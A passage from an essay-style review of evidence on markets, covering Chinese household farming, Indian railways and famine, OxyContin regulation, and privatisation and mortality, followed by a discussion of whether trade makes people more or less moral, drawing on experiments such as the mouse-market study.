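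Comparisons of whole countries prove little. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, scores countries every year for "economic freedom". People in the top quarter of countries are far richer than people in the bottom quarter and live well over a decade longer. But the score includes the quality of a country's courts and the stability of its currency, which are largely achievements of government. Rich countries can also better afford honest judges, so wealth may be a cause of a high score as well as a result. And a civil war lowers the score, incomes and life expectancy together.

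A more credible method is to compare places that a market reached with similar places that it had not yet reached. Suppose that deaths in dry years fall from 50 to 40 per thousand in districts that get a railway, and from 50 to 45 in districts that don't. The estimated effect of the railway is

(40 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −5

or five fewer deaths per thousand. The second bracket stands in for what would have happened to the first group of districts anyway. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and critics of such studies usually argue that they would not have.

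### Household farming in China

Until the late 1970s, most Chinese villagers farmed in production teams that shared out the harvest. If 25 households shared equally, a household that grew another 100 kilograms of rice would keep 4. Team leaders could not easily tell who was working hard in scattered fields. Under the "household responsibility system", each family farmed its own plot, delivered a quota to the state and kept or sold the rest, so all of the extra 100 kilograms belonged to the family. About 1 per cent of teams had switched by the end of 1979, and 98 per cent by the end of 1983. McMillan, Zhu and Whalley report that farm output rose by over 50 per cent between 1978 and 1984.

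The switch was not the only change in those years. In 1979 the state raised the price it paid for crops beyond the quota by about 41 per cent. Farmers also got more chemical fertiliser and better seed. To separate these causes, Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, used the fact that provinces switched at different times. He compared 28 provinces between 1970 and 1987, allowing for the land, labour, fertiliser, tractors and animals each used. By his estimate, a province that switched completely produced about a fifth more from the same inputs, and the switch accounted for about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices also helped, mainly because they led farmers to use more inputs. The other market reforms had very little effect.

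Economists still dispute the figure of one half. *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* reviews estimates that range from at most 20 per cent of the growth in crop value to 78 per cent of the growth in productivity. Its authors, Sun and Chen, regard a criticism by Xu (2012) as the most serious. Lin had compared each year's harvest with how many teams had switched by the end of that year, but a switch in December could not have affected that autumn's harvest. When Xu used the previous year's figure instead, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Chris Bramall had earlier found that Sichuan counties that switched late grew no more slowly than those that switched early.

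Provinces did not switch at random, since the government at first allowed only poor and remote areas to experiment. Sun and Chen replied to Lin with a design that used the weather to isolate the effect of the switch. Bad weather also pushed villages to abandon collective farming, as a severe drought did in Anhui province in 1978. Assuming that last year's drought affects this year's harvest only by changing how people farm, they estimated that switching raised output by roughly 30 to 35 per cent, more than Lin had thought.

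Their answer to Xu is weaker than it looks. Once they controlled for everything that affected all provinces in a given year, the weather hardly predicted which provinces had switched. They therefore replaced that control with one for national prices, so their estimate relies partly on comparing the years before the reform with the years after it. Lin's design was valuable because it avoided that comparison. A drought could also reduce the next year's harvest directly, for instance by killing draught animals. The switch probably raised output, since villagers took political risks to begin it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

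It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to markets. Villages still owned the land and generally divided its use by family size, and the state still bought most of the crop. If Lin is right that freer trade added little, the main gain came from letting families keep what they grew, which would have raised effort even if they had sold none of it. Sun and Chen also found higher output where more land was irrigated, and collective labour had built much of the irrigation. Still, the growth reached poor people quickly. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen (2007) estimated that about half of China's reduction in extreme poverty between 1980 and 2001 came in the first few years of the 1980s.

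### Railways and famine in India

Colonial India is a more direct test of trade, because the British government was reluctant to interfere in the grain market and expected merchants to relieve local shortages. From 1861 to 1906 the country had eleven officially declared famines, which killed somewhere between 15 and 35 million people. Most struck only one region, so there was usually grain elsewhere. Over the same decades, the railway reached one district after another.

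Economic theory doesn't settle whether this should have helped. Suppose half the crop fails in a district with no railway and the price of grain doubles. A farmer who sells his whole crop earns as much as before, while people who have to buy grain go hungry. With a railway, grain comes in and the price hardly moves. The buyers are safer, but the farmer loses half his income. Mohandas Gandhi thought railways had made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain and the trains took it "to the dearest markets".

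Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, graded the severity of famine in 125 districts in each year from 1875 to 1919. Before a district had a railway, poor rains made famine much more likely, and afterwards the link almost disappeared. They called that analysis preliminary. Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, followed the effect from rainfall to prices, incomes and deaths in 239 districts. Their estimates imply the following effects of a shortfall of 10 centimetres of rain:

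| | Before the railway | After the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Crop prices | +4.4% | +0.1% |
| Farm income in money | −9% | −16% |
| Farm income in what it could buy | −18% | −6% |
| Death rate | +1.2% | +0.2% |

Farmers' money incomes became more sensitive to rainfall, but steadier prices more than made up for it. As a check, Burgess and Donaldson also looked at deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, which famine should not much affect. Neither rainfall nor railways had a detectable effect on these deaths.

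The British planned the railways largely for military reasons, which makes it less likely that they chose districts that were already becoming safer. Donaldson found in *Railroads and the Raj* that railways raised real farm income by 18 per cent in the districts that got them, whereas lines that officials had approved and surveyed but never built had no effect. However, railways can carry people and relief supplies as well as merchants' grain, and Burgess and Donaldson accept that some of the effect may have come that way. From the 1880s, provincial famine codes also provided for public works, which paid hungry people wages to buy grain and were easier to run where trains could bring food.

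The results measure how deaths responded to the weather, not how many people died overall. In Burgess and Donaldson's data, the year-to-year variation in death rates fell by about half between 1870 and 1930, but the recorded average rose slightly, from 31.8 to 35.4 per thousand. Officials missed many deaths, so the rise may only reflect better records. Historians who disagree about British rule tend to stress one or the other of these facts. Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023) points to the sharp and lasting fall in famine deaths from about 1900, when India was still a colony. *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* replies that Indian death rates between 1921 and 1950 were still higher than England's in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and reports the view that policies favouring export crops left less food for Indians. Both accounts could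 be true, since trade may have protected people from a bad monsoon while doing little about malaria, bad water or low wages.

Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, found that railways harmed neighbouring regions that had none. Even a district with a railway was safe from famine only while the trains ran. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the war effort took over many of the trains that could have carried rice.

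### Who gains from innovation

Merchants who sent grain by rail made a profit, but the people it kept alive gained much more. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly as lower prices.

Nordhaus could not observe these gains directly, so he compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits. When an innovation lowers the cost of producing something, an innovator without rivals could leave the price unchanged and keep the whole saving, while in a market full of imitators the price would fall by as much as the cost. He concluded that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that competition erodes this share by about 20 per cent a year.

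For example, suppose a new method of making glass saves 100 dollars a year from now on. The innovator keeps 7 dollars in the first year, 5.60 in the second, 4.48 in the third, and so on. If we discount future dollars at 9 per cent a year, so that 1.09 dollars next year is worth 1 dollar today, the innovator's share is worth about 26 dollars and the whole saving about 1,211, so the innovator keeps about 2.2 per cent. A lower discount rate would make the innovator's share smaller, because more of the total would come from distant years in which imitators have competed the profit away.

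NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* concludes that investors in the internet boom of the late 1990s may have overestimated how much of the gain the new companies could keep. Nordhaus's estimate is some of the best evidence that competition passes gains on to people who did nothing to produce them, but it has weaknesses. He treated all productivity growth as the result of innovation, including growth from public research or better schooling, and a firm captures little of a gain it did not create. The data also end in 2001, before a few technology companies became some of the most profitable in history.

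Other researchers avoid the first problem by measuring spillovers more directly. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* describes studies that relate one firm's productivity to the research that other firms paid for. With any of these methods, productivity statistics still leave out most harm to third parties, so leaded petrol would have counted as a gain regardless of its harm to children.

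### A painkiller and a state's paperwork

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996. The company promoted it heavily to doctors for ordinary long-term pain and played down the risk of addiction. In 2007, an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about that risk. Users soon learned that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. Overdose deaths in the United States rose for most of the 25 years after the launch, but many other things changed in that time, including the supply of heroin and the number of secure jobs for people without a degree.

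California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special triplicate forms, with one copy for a state agency. Doctors disliked the forms, and internal documents that courts later unsealed show that Purdue regarded the rule as a serious obstacle to sales. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), by Abby Alpert, William Evans and colleagues, uses the largely accidental comparison this created between the five states and the rest. The supply of OxyContin per person was more than 50 per cent lower in the triplicate states in the years after its launch. Those states had higher rates of overdose death than the others before 1996 but lower rates soon afterwards, and the gap kept growing for two decades, although most of them had dropped the forms by then. The study estimates that the other states would have had roughly a third fewer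 overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had been as little exposed to the drug.

The main difficulty is that the comparison rests on only five states, four of which are among the largest in the country. The heroin sold in California and Texas was also harder to mix with fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent deaths, than the kind sold in most eastern states. That might explain part of the gap in later years, but not why the gap opened long before fentanyl was common. Alpert and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the triplicate states with other large states and with states that monitored prescriptions electronically.

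These deaths occurred in a market that was only partly free. Purdue had a patent, a federal agency had approved the drug and its label, and insurers paid for many of the tablets. Yet the case fits the account of selling to a weakness unusually well, because the patient could not judge the product, the doctor learned about it largely from the seller, and each new dependent user added to sales. In five states, a form that took doctors a few extra minutes to fill in kept the harm down.

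### Deaths by product

In 2023, Anna Gilmore and colleagues published a much larger estimate of harm in a *Lancet* series on the "commercial determinants of health". They reported that four kinds of product (tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and fossil fuels) account for at least a third of deaths worldwide each year. They did not claim that business is generally bad for health, and they acknowledged that many companies contribute to good health.

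Estimates of this kind combine two figures, the share of people exposed to a risk, p, and the number of times more likely exposed people are to die, R. The share of deaths due to the risk is then

p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

If a quarter of adults smoke and smokers die at twice the rate of others, the formula gives 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent of deaths. This compares the actual world with one in which nobody smokes, not one in which nobody sells cigarettes for profit. Part of the harm evidently comes from the product, whoever sells it. The largest cigarette maker in the world is a Chinese state monopoly, and the Soviet state earned a large part of its revenue from vodka while drinking killed many of its citizens.

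For fossil fuels, the comparison leaves out even more. The smoke from burning them kills millions of people a year, but the fuels also heat homes, power hospitals and supply the raw material for fertiliser. The calculation counts the deaths they cause without subtracting the deaths they prevent. A useful estimate would compare present use with what would happen under, say, a tax equal to the harm from the smoke. This objection is much weaker for tobacco, because a world without cigarettes would lose little except some enjoyment. The figure of one third is best read as a measure of how much is at stake in the way governments regulate these products. How much of that third markets are responsible for depends on how much less people would smoke, drink and burn fossil fuels if nobody profited from persuading them to, which the formula does not measure.

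### Privatisation after communism

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. No industrial country had seen such a fall in peacetime since the Second World War. During those years the state was selling or giving away thousands of companies, and researchers have argued ever since about whether this privatization caused deaths.

David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002 in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009). They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it had used vouchers and giveaways to transfer at least a quarter of its large state companies to private owners within two years. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate of working-age men. They suggested that unemployment was part of the reason, because Soviet factories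 had often provided housing, clinics and childcare as well as wages. They found no significant effect in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a church, union, club or other social organisation.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the result disappeared when they corrected the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect deaths, or allowed each country its own trend in mortality. They also compared regions inside Russia and found no sign that deaths rose more where privatisation had gone further. Some countries also fit the original claim poorly. The Czech Republic privatised quickly and its people lived longer, while Belarus privatised very little and its death rate rose.

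Another explanation is alcohol. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign that sharply reduced drinking, and many men who would otherwise have died in the late 1980s survived. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) argued that the end of the campaign explains a large part of the deaths that followed, because the men it had kept alive began drinking again. On this view, the transition was less lethal than it looks. But losing a job may kill people partly by leading them to drink, so the two explanations overlap.

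Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) studied 20 Russian towns that each depended on a single industry. They matched towns that had privatised quickly with similar towns that had privatised slowly. Interviewers asked roughly 14,000 residents when their parents, siblings and partners had been born and had died, and how those family members had lived. After the researchers allowed for differences such as smoking, drinking and poverty, the death rate among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the towns that had privatised quickly, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 26 per cent.

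This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, since the towns shared a government, a currency and the end of the alcohol campaign. But twenty towns is a small number, and the lower end of the margin is close to no effect. Interviewers could ask only about people who had a surviving relative in the town, and families that moved away might have been different. Adjusting for drinking could hide part of the harm if men drank because they had lost their jobs. Rapid privatisation seems likely to have raised deaths in places where one factory supplied nearly everything, but the effect across whole countries remains unproved. The comparison is also between fast and slow privatisation, so it provides very little evidence about whether people would have been better off if the state had kept the factories.

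### Poverty and life expectancy today

The World Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than 3 dollars a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. In June 2025 it estimated that about 808 million people, or 9.9 per cent of the world's population, would be below that line that year. By the same standard, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, when the population was much smaller. The Global Burden of Disease study, published in the *Lancet* in October 2025, put life expectancy in 2023 at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, over 20 years more than in 1950.

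Defenders of markets often cite figures on falling poverty, and trade very likely contributed to the fall. Much of it took place in China, and poor countries that stayed largely closed to trade have seldom grown quickly for long. However, China combined markets with state banks, state-owned industries and tight control of capital, so both admirers and critics of free markets can claim its success. The figures also depend on what surveys count. If a family used to gather firewood from common land and now has to buy it, its recorded spending may rise even though its home is no warmer.

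Life expectancy is even harder to attribute. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of it came from things such as vaccination, insecticides and cleaner water. China's life expectancy rose from the mid-forties around 1950 to the mid-sixties by 1980, mostly without markets and despite a famine under central planning that killed tens of millions of people. Public health campaigns still need cheap drugs and pumps, and companies that sell in competitive markets have made many of them.

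### When trade leaves people better off

Each study compares somewhat more of a particular market with somewhat less. None compares a society that has markets with one that has none, so together they cannot show whether markets as a whole help or harm people. They do support the narrower claim that trade tends to leave people better off when they own something worth selling, can judge what they buy, and can turn to somebody else if a deal is bad.

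Land is the clearest example of the first condition. Chinese villages gave nearly every family a plot before they let families keep the surplus, so hardly anyone started with nothing, unlike the landless workers in Coles and Hammond's model. This was close to the approach based on the second welfare theorem, which is to redistribute first and then let people trade. A landless Indian labourer was less secure, even after the railway came, because cheap grain helped him only while he had paid work.

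Grain markets and OxyContin turned out so differently largely because buyers could judge grain much better than they could judge OxyContin. When buyers can't judge a product, more effort by the seller can do more harm, so buyers depend much more on someone outside the sale to check the seller's claims. That check can also fail, as it did when federal regulators approved OxyContin's label.

Workers need time, as well as the legal right, to find other jobs. When a town's only large employer closed in 1993, its workers were legally free to work elsewhere, but in many towns there were no other jobs, and their flats and clinics had come with the jobs they lost. Selling the factories more slowly would have given other employers time to appear. Competition eventually helps workers much as Nordhaus found it helps consumers, but a man who loses his job at fifty may not live long enough to benefit.

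## Whether trading makes people kinder or more callous

Markets may change people's character, as well as how long they live and how much they earn. Most lives go better among honest and generous neighbours, so a change in character would itself be a benefit or a harm. Markets also depend partly on honesty, since no contract can spell out how carefully a builder should work where nobody will look. If trading gradually made people less honest, the other benefits of markets would shrink as markets spread.

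### Three old theories and what they predict

Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found that writers had contradicted one another on this subject for two centuries, mostly without noticing. In the eighteenth century the usual view was that commerce civilises people. Montesquieu wrote that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. Samuel Ricard, in a handbook on commerce first published in 1704, explained that merchants learn to be honest and prudent, or at least to appear so, because they need other people to trust them with credit. Adam Smith thought the Dutch, the most commercial nation in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word. But Montesquieu had doubts. *Markets as Unintentionally Moral Wealth Creators* quotes his remark that hospitality is rare in commercial countries and notable among bandit peoples.

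The opposite view, that commerce destroys the morals it depends on, became common in the nineteenth century. The economist Fred Hirsch gave a modern version in 1976. He argued that markets depend on people being truthful and restrained, virtues they learned from older, largely religious ways of life. In markets people learn to look after their own advantage, so each generation passes on less of what it inherited.

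Other writers complained that commerce was too weak to change much. They said merchants in Germany and Latin America had deferred to the old landowning families instead of replacing them. Joseph Schumpeter, writing during the First World War, blamed the war on warlike attitudes that capitalism had not been strong enough to remove. Hirschman noticed that these writers implicitly assumed commerce would have civilised people if it had been stronger.

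These theories make different predictions. If commerce civilises, people who trade more should treat strangers better. If commerce is too weak, trade should make little difference where landlords or clans have kept their power. If commerce uses up inherited morals, behaviour should get worse over generations. This last prediction is hard to test, because people in a trading village may behave well today only because they still have some of their inherited morals.

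Hirschman thought that commerce probably strengthens and weakens morals at the same time. On that view, the question is why one effect outweighs the other in a particular place.

### A mouse for ten euros

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, reported an experiment in which some participants decided alone whether to accept 10 euros and let a laboratory kill a healthy young mouse, or refuse and let the mouse live out its natural life of about two years. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that these participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how the laboratory would kill it. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less.

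Another 72 people traded in pairs, each made up of a buyer and a seller with a mouse in her care. If they agreed on a price, they divided 20 euros and the mouse died. At a price of 8 euros, for example, the seller received 8 and the buyer kept 12. About 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a larger market, with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was about 76 per cent, and the price of a mouse fell sharply. When the goods raised no moral issue, it made little difference whether people decided alone or in a market, which suggests that the participants had not simply become keener to trade in general.

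(The laboratory had no further use for these mice and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved some lives.)

The universities' press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), drew the broad conclusion that markets reduce moral concern, citing people who object to child labour but ignore their own standards when they shop for cheap clothes. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called that conclusion unfounded and argued that the results should be read in the opposite way.

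The falling price is weak evidence. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at least two sellers cannot make a deal, so sellers undercut one another even if they care about the mice. Matthias Sutter and colleagues later ran laboratory markets with and without harm to outsiders and found that moral concern affected how many trades people made, while prices depended mostly on the numbers of buyers and sellers. This suggests that the share of sellers willing to trade is a better measure of their scruples than the price they accept.

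That measure has drawn objections too. A reply in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, also titled *Morals and Markets*, pointed out that the experiment's groups differed in several ways at once. The traders had a partner and could bargain, while the people in the first group faced a single choice. The wording of the instructions may also have mattered. Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes them as telling participants that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care".

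The most damaging difference was that people who decided alone did so once, while traders went through a series of rounds in which they could get used to the idea or give in after holding out. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir therefore added a group who decided alone repeatedly. They reproduced the original gap between people who decided once and people who traded repeatedly, but the new group became about as willing to cause harm as the traders. Much of the apparent effect of markets was probably an effect of facing the same temptation many times.

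That does not fully excuse markets, since they put the same temptation in front of people day after day. But not everyone gives in. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* describes laboratory markets in which firms could make a cheap product that harmed an outsider or a more expensive one that did no harm. About 45 per cent of the products traded were harmless, whereas people who cared only about money would have traded none of these. This share held steady as people gained experience. The participants still showed less concern for outsiders than people who made a similar choice on their own, outside a market.

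### Forty-five tests of the same idea

A single experiment can mislead because of a quirk in its design. To deal with this problem, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), they randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs they received and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

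On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If you picked one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would behave less morally about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

The results also varied a good deal with the design. Each test had about 400 participants, so chance alone would typically move its result by about 0.1 standard deviations. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects varied between designs by about 0.16, or 1.6 times as much. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on −0.09, competition would make people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten, no matter how many people took part. A single striking result, such as the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

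These tests covered several kinds of competition, including prize contests, which are not markets. They also lasted minutes, whereas Montesquieu and Hirsch had in mind effects on people over a lifetime or across generations.

### Evidence from people who live by trade

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) looked for longer-lasting effects in fifteen populations, including foragers, herders and wage earners. In their simplest game, one person received a sum of money and could give any part of it to an anonymous member of the same community. Hadza foragers in Tanzania gave away about a quarter on average, and Americans in rural Missouri gave nearly half. The researchers measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of its food that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Where that share was 20 percentage points higher, people typically gave away 2 or 3 percentage points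 more of the money.

This correlation could have arisen in other ways. Communities whose members already dealt fairly with one another may have found it easier to trade. People used to money may also think a game with cash calls for fair shares, while a hunter who divides meat generously every week may not. In an earlier study by the same group, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia were among the most generous players. They hunt in large crews and divide each whale by elaborate rules, so people can learn to share without much help from markets.

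In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke studied the folk tales of 943 pre-industrial societies. Societies that had used money and traded with other communities more often told stories about trust, guilt and moral duties that extend to everyone. Enke went further than Henrich in trying to show that trade caused the difference. He compared neighbouring societies, and he treated two sources of trade as unrelated to morals: nearness to old trade routes, and variety in the local environment, which gives people different goods to exchange. But trade routes also bring preachers and new stories, so he seems right to call the causal evidence tentative. Folk tales may also reflect what people admired more than what they did.

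Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, rather than comparing whole societies. In these villages, one household may live mainly by hunting and fishing for itself while its neighbours earn and spend money. Participants played a game in which they could gain by secretly breaking a rule. People who took part in markets were more honest towards anonymous strangers than people who did not. They were also equally honest towards strangers and fellow villagers, while those who did not take part were more honest towards fellow villagers.

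The villagers shared the same weather, shops and local officials, so these can't explain the difference. The study also controlled for people's childhoods and family ties. But nobody assigned villagers to hunting or paid work, and people already comfortable with strangers may be more likely to choose jobs that involve dealing with them.

Devesh Rustagi's work in Ethiopia provides somewhat better evidence of causation. He compared communities at different distances from markets and found that exposure to markets strengthened civic values and led communities to make more rules against opportunism. Families did not choose where the markets were, so it is less likely that the result reflects honest people choosing to trade. His conclusion holds only if the places with markets did not differ in other ways that affect cooperation, and the pattern may not hold outside rural Ethiopia.

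The field studies mostly favour Montesquieu, while the laboratory evidence leans slightly the other way. They may not conflict, because they measure different things. In the field studies, people who live by trade decide how to treat a stranger in a game, and usually nobody is buying anything. In the mouse experiment, two people make a deal at the expense of a mouse, which has no say in it. A shopkeeper could be scrupulous with every customer and still stock shirts sewn by children, because trade gives her daily practice in treating customers fairly but not in thinking about people she never meets.

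### "If I don't, someone else will"

A sale needs two people, so each can put part of the blame on the other. In a large market, a seller has a further excuse, because refusing may only hand the sale to a rival. If one of the nine mouse sellers refuses, the seven buyers can still find seven other sellers, so she saves her own mouse but just as many mice may die.

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) tested how much this reasoning matters outside a market. They put people in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed to the killing, eight mice died. More people agreed than when each decided alone about a single mouse, largely because they expected someone else in the group to agree anyway. People on committees and in armies can make the same excuse, so it isn't unique to markets, though sellers who face competition can use it very often.

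In most markets the excuse is only partly true. When a seller withdraws, the price rises a little. Other sellers then offer more, but some buyers also give up. Say that each extra dollar on the price brings out s more tonnes from other sellers and puts buyers off d tonnes. If one seller withdraws Q tonnes, total sales fall by

Q × d / (s + d)

If a coal dealer stops selling 100 tonnes a year in a market where the elasticity of supply (s) is 3 and the elasticity of demand (d) is 1, people burn 25 tonnes less coal, because her rivals replace the other 75. The excuse that someone else will sell the coal is then three-quarters true, and even someone who counts only consequences would hold her responsible for a quarter of the harm. A person who thinks it wrong to take part in a harm, whatever others do, will reject the excuse even when it is wholly true.

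People also seem to be selective about using the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." In an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, participants didn't rely on it when a clear social norm condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to behave selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. This helps explain why experimental results vary so much, since experiments involve different temptations, some of which people condemn much more firmly than others. It also suggests that public disapproval can restrain sellers even when each could easily be replaced.

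Reputation can have the opposite effect. A trader who has kept her promises for twenty years to keep her customers may become honest by habit, even with people she will never see again. Ricard's merchant might have faked good manners at first and later acquired them. But fear of losing customers protects only people who can find out how the merchant behaves, which again excludes most third parties.

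### When competition wears down scruples

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *The Morality of Markets* (2024) that fiercer competition often has no effect on sellers' ethical standards, although many people think it obviously lowers them. Their reason is that a seller who wants to attract customers can cut her price instead of behaving badly.

A simplified example shows the reasoning. An accountant charges 50 dollars and has costs of 30. If she bent the tax rules, her service would be worth 10 dollars more to each client, but she dislikes doing this so much that she would give up 12 dollars per client to avoid it. Some of her rivals bend the rules and also charge 50. She can match their offer by staying honest and charging 40:

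- honest at 40 dollars: 40 − 30 = 10
- bending the rules at 50 dollars: 50 − 30 − 12 = 8

Honesty is better for her by 2 dollars. If competition drives the rivals' fee down to 41 dollars, she can charge 31 and stay honest, for a gain of 1, or charge 41 and bend the rules, for a loss of 1. Honesty is still better by 2 dollars. An accountant who would give up only 8 dollars to stay honest would bend the rules in both cases. Competition doesn't change conduct in this example because it doesn't change how much accountants care about honesty or how much the client gains when they bend the rules.

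The argument fails if the accountant cannot change her price. Suppose the law fixes the fee at 50 dollars. With 100 clients, she earns 100 × 20 = 2,000 dollars by staying honest. If she bends the rules, each client is worth only 8 dollars to her after she allows for her distaste, so she needs more than 250 clients to come out ahead. Where clients seldom switch accountants, bending the rules might raise her total to 120, and she will stay honest, but where competition is fierce it might raise her total to 300, and she will bend them. This may be a reason for extra care where providers compete at fixed prices, as hospitals and state-funded schools sometimes do.

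It also fails for sellers who have no profit to give up. If rivals who bend the rules charge 35 dollars, an honest accountant must charge 25, which is less than her costs. She can leave the profession, but a charity that offers the same service to poor families may think it more important to stay open, which it can do only by bending the rules too. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore warn that intense competition can lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers, who may need protection.

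The model shows how people with fixed scruples will behave, and it is a good answer to the claim that competition must corrupt everyone. But it also suggests that less scrupulous people may prosper more. In the example, the dishonest accountant makes 20 dollars a client and the honest one makes 10, so the dishonest one has twice as much to spend on a second office. Alchian's filter would favour her even if competition never made anyone less scrupulous.

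### Putting a price on a favour

Debra Satz worries more about payment than about competition. In *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?* (2019), she describes six day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness doubled, and parents kept coming late even after the centres dropped the fine three months later. Apparently, parents had felt an obligation to the staff but came to see lateness as something they could buy.

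She also reports a study by the economist Bruno Frey in which offering people money made them less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. Some may have seen acceptance as a civic duty until the offer made it look like taking a bribe. Richard Titmuss had similarly predicted that people would become less willing to give blood if hospitals paid for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that people who like giving blood can keep giving it when others sell theirs. Satz thinks the evidence has proved Arrow wrong, because a gift of blood means something different once blood has a price of fifty dollars.

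This goes too far on blood itself. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of rewards for donors, such as gift cards and days off work, and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. But small gifts may not change the meaning of giving the way an open market would. Satz herself says that payment doesn't always drive out good motives and that nobody can tell in advance what the net effect will be.

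Another of her examples concerns students of economics. In experiments by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, people divided money between a private account, which they kept, and a public account, which the experimenters increased and shared equally. If ten people take part and the experimenters double the public account, each dollar put in yields two dollars for the group but 20 cents for the giver. Across eleven versions of the experiment, people put about 49 per cent of their money into the public account. First-year graduate students in economics put in 20 per cent. Studying market theory may make people more selfish, or people who choose to study economics may already differ from others. Neither explanation involves the students trading.

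Satz makes a broader argument that does not rest on these experiments. People cooperate more easily when they share beliefs, expect to keep meeting, deal face to face, have a lot to gain from cooperating, and can talk things over. Markets weaken all of these conditions because they bring together strangers who can leave at any time. A family that can hire a private security guard has less reason to join its neighbours in making the street safe, and the neighbours then find the work harder and less rewarding.

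Satz identifies real harms, but she leaves out other ways that strangers come to trust each other. In experiments in Greenland, people who took part in markets were more honest with strangers, even though markets had given them more chances to leave. Satz may still be right about neighbourhoods, since the experiments did not test whether people would give their time to a residents' committee. She thinks people can overcome most of the problem by supporting groups they have a say in, such as neighbourhood councils, and by limiting inequality and the sale of some property to outsiders.

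### Customers and friends

Other critics fear that people who spend their days treating one another as means to an end may begin to treat their friends that way too. Badhwar (2008), in *Friendship and commercial societies*, replies that these critics misunderstand both markets and friendship.

Badhwar starts with the example that best suits the critics, a stranger who sells her a hot dog for two dollars. Neither knows anything about the other's life, and any other vendor would do. But the same is true of two members of a squash club who meet for a single game, or of an audience and an actor. She argues that such dealings are impersonal because they are brief. If the squash players meet every week, they begin to miss each other when one is away, and a regular customer may feel the same about a vendor. Business partners can grow closer still, and her example is Jewish diamond merchants in New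 York who close deals worth millions with a handshake.

Even a brief sale involves some respect. The customer does not steal a bag of crisps when the vendor turns round, and the vendor charges a lord and a labourer the same price. Badhwar contrasts this with feudal society, where people depended on a master and custom largely decided their friends and enemies. Once people could earn a living among strangers, they could leave a bad master and choose friends for their character. She also credits commercial society with making marriage for love common.

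Part of this case is hard to dispute. Someone who can find other work doesn't have to flatter her employer, and it is easier to be friends with a person who has no power over you. But cities, schools and the rule of law grew up alongside commerce, and Badhwar does little to separate their effects from those of commerce. She also counts only voluntary, honest exchange as a proper market relationship, so she can treat fraud and lobbying as departures from the market. This makes her case stronger for an ideal of commerce than for the markets people actually use. The diamond merchants trust each other partly because they belong to a close religious community that can punish a cheat, and Hirsch expected markets to wear away that sort of inherited support.

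In *Why the Market?*, Storr (2009) adds that many people make friends at work, and that cheap travel and telephones help them keep friends who live far away. The political scientist Robert Putnam found that Americans joined fewer clubs and saw their friends less than in the past, and he thought friendships at work were too casual to make up for the loss. But Storr points out that Putnam attributed only about 10 per cent of the decline to changes in work, and blamed television for much of the rest. Storr suggests that if people prefer television to bowling leagues, they may not have valued the leagues much. That conclusion is hasty, because a person may stay at home mainly because her friends have stopped going out, like the students who used TikTok because everyone else did.

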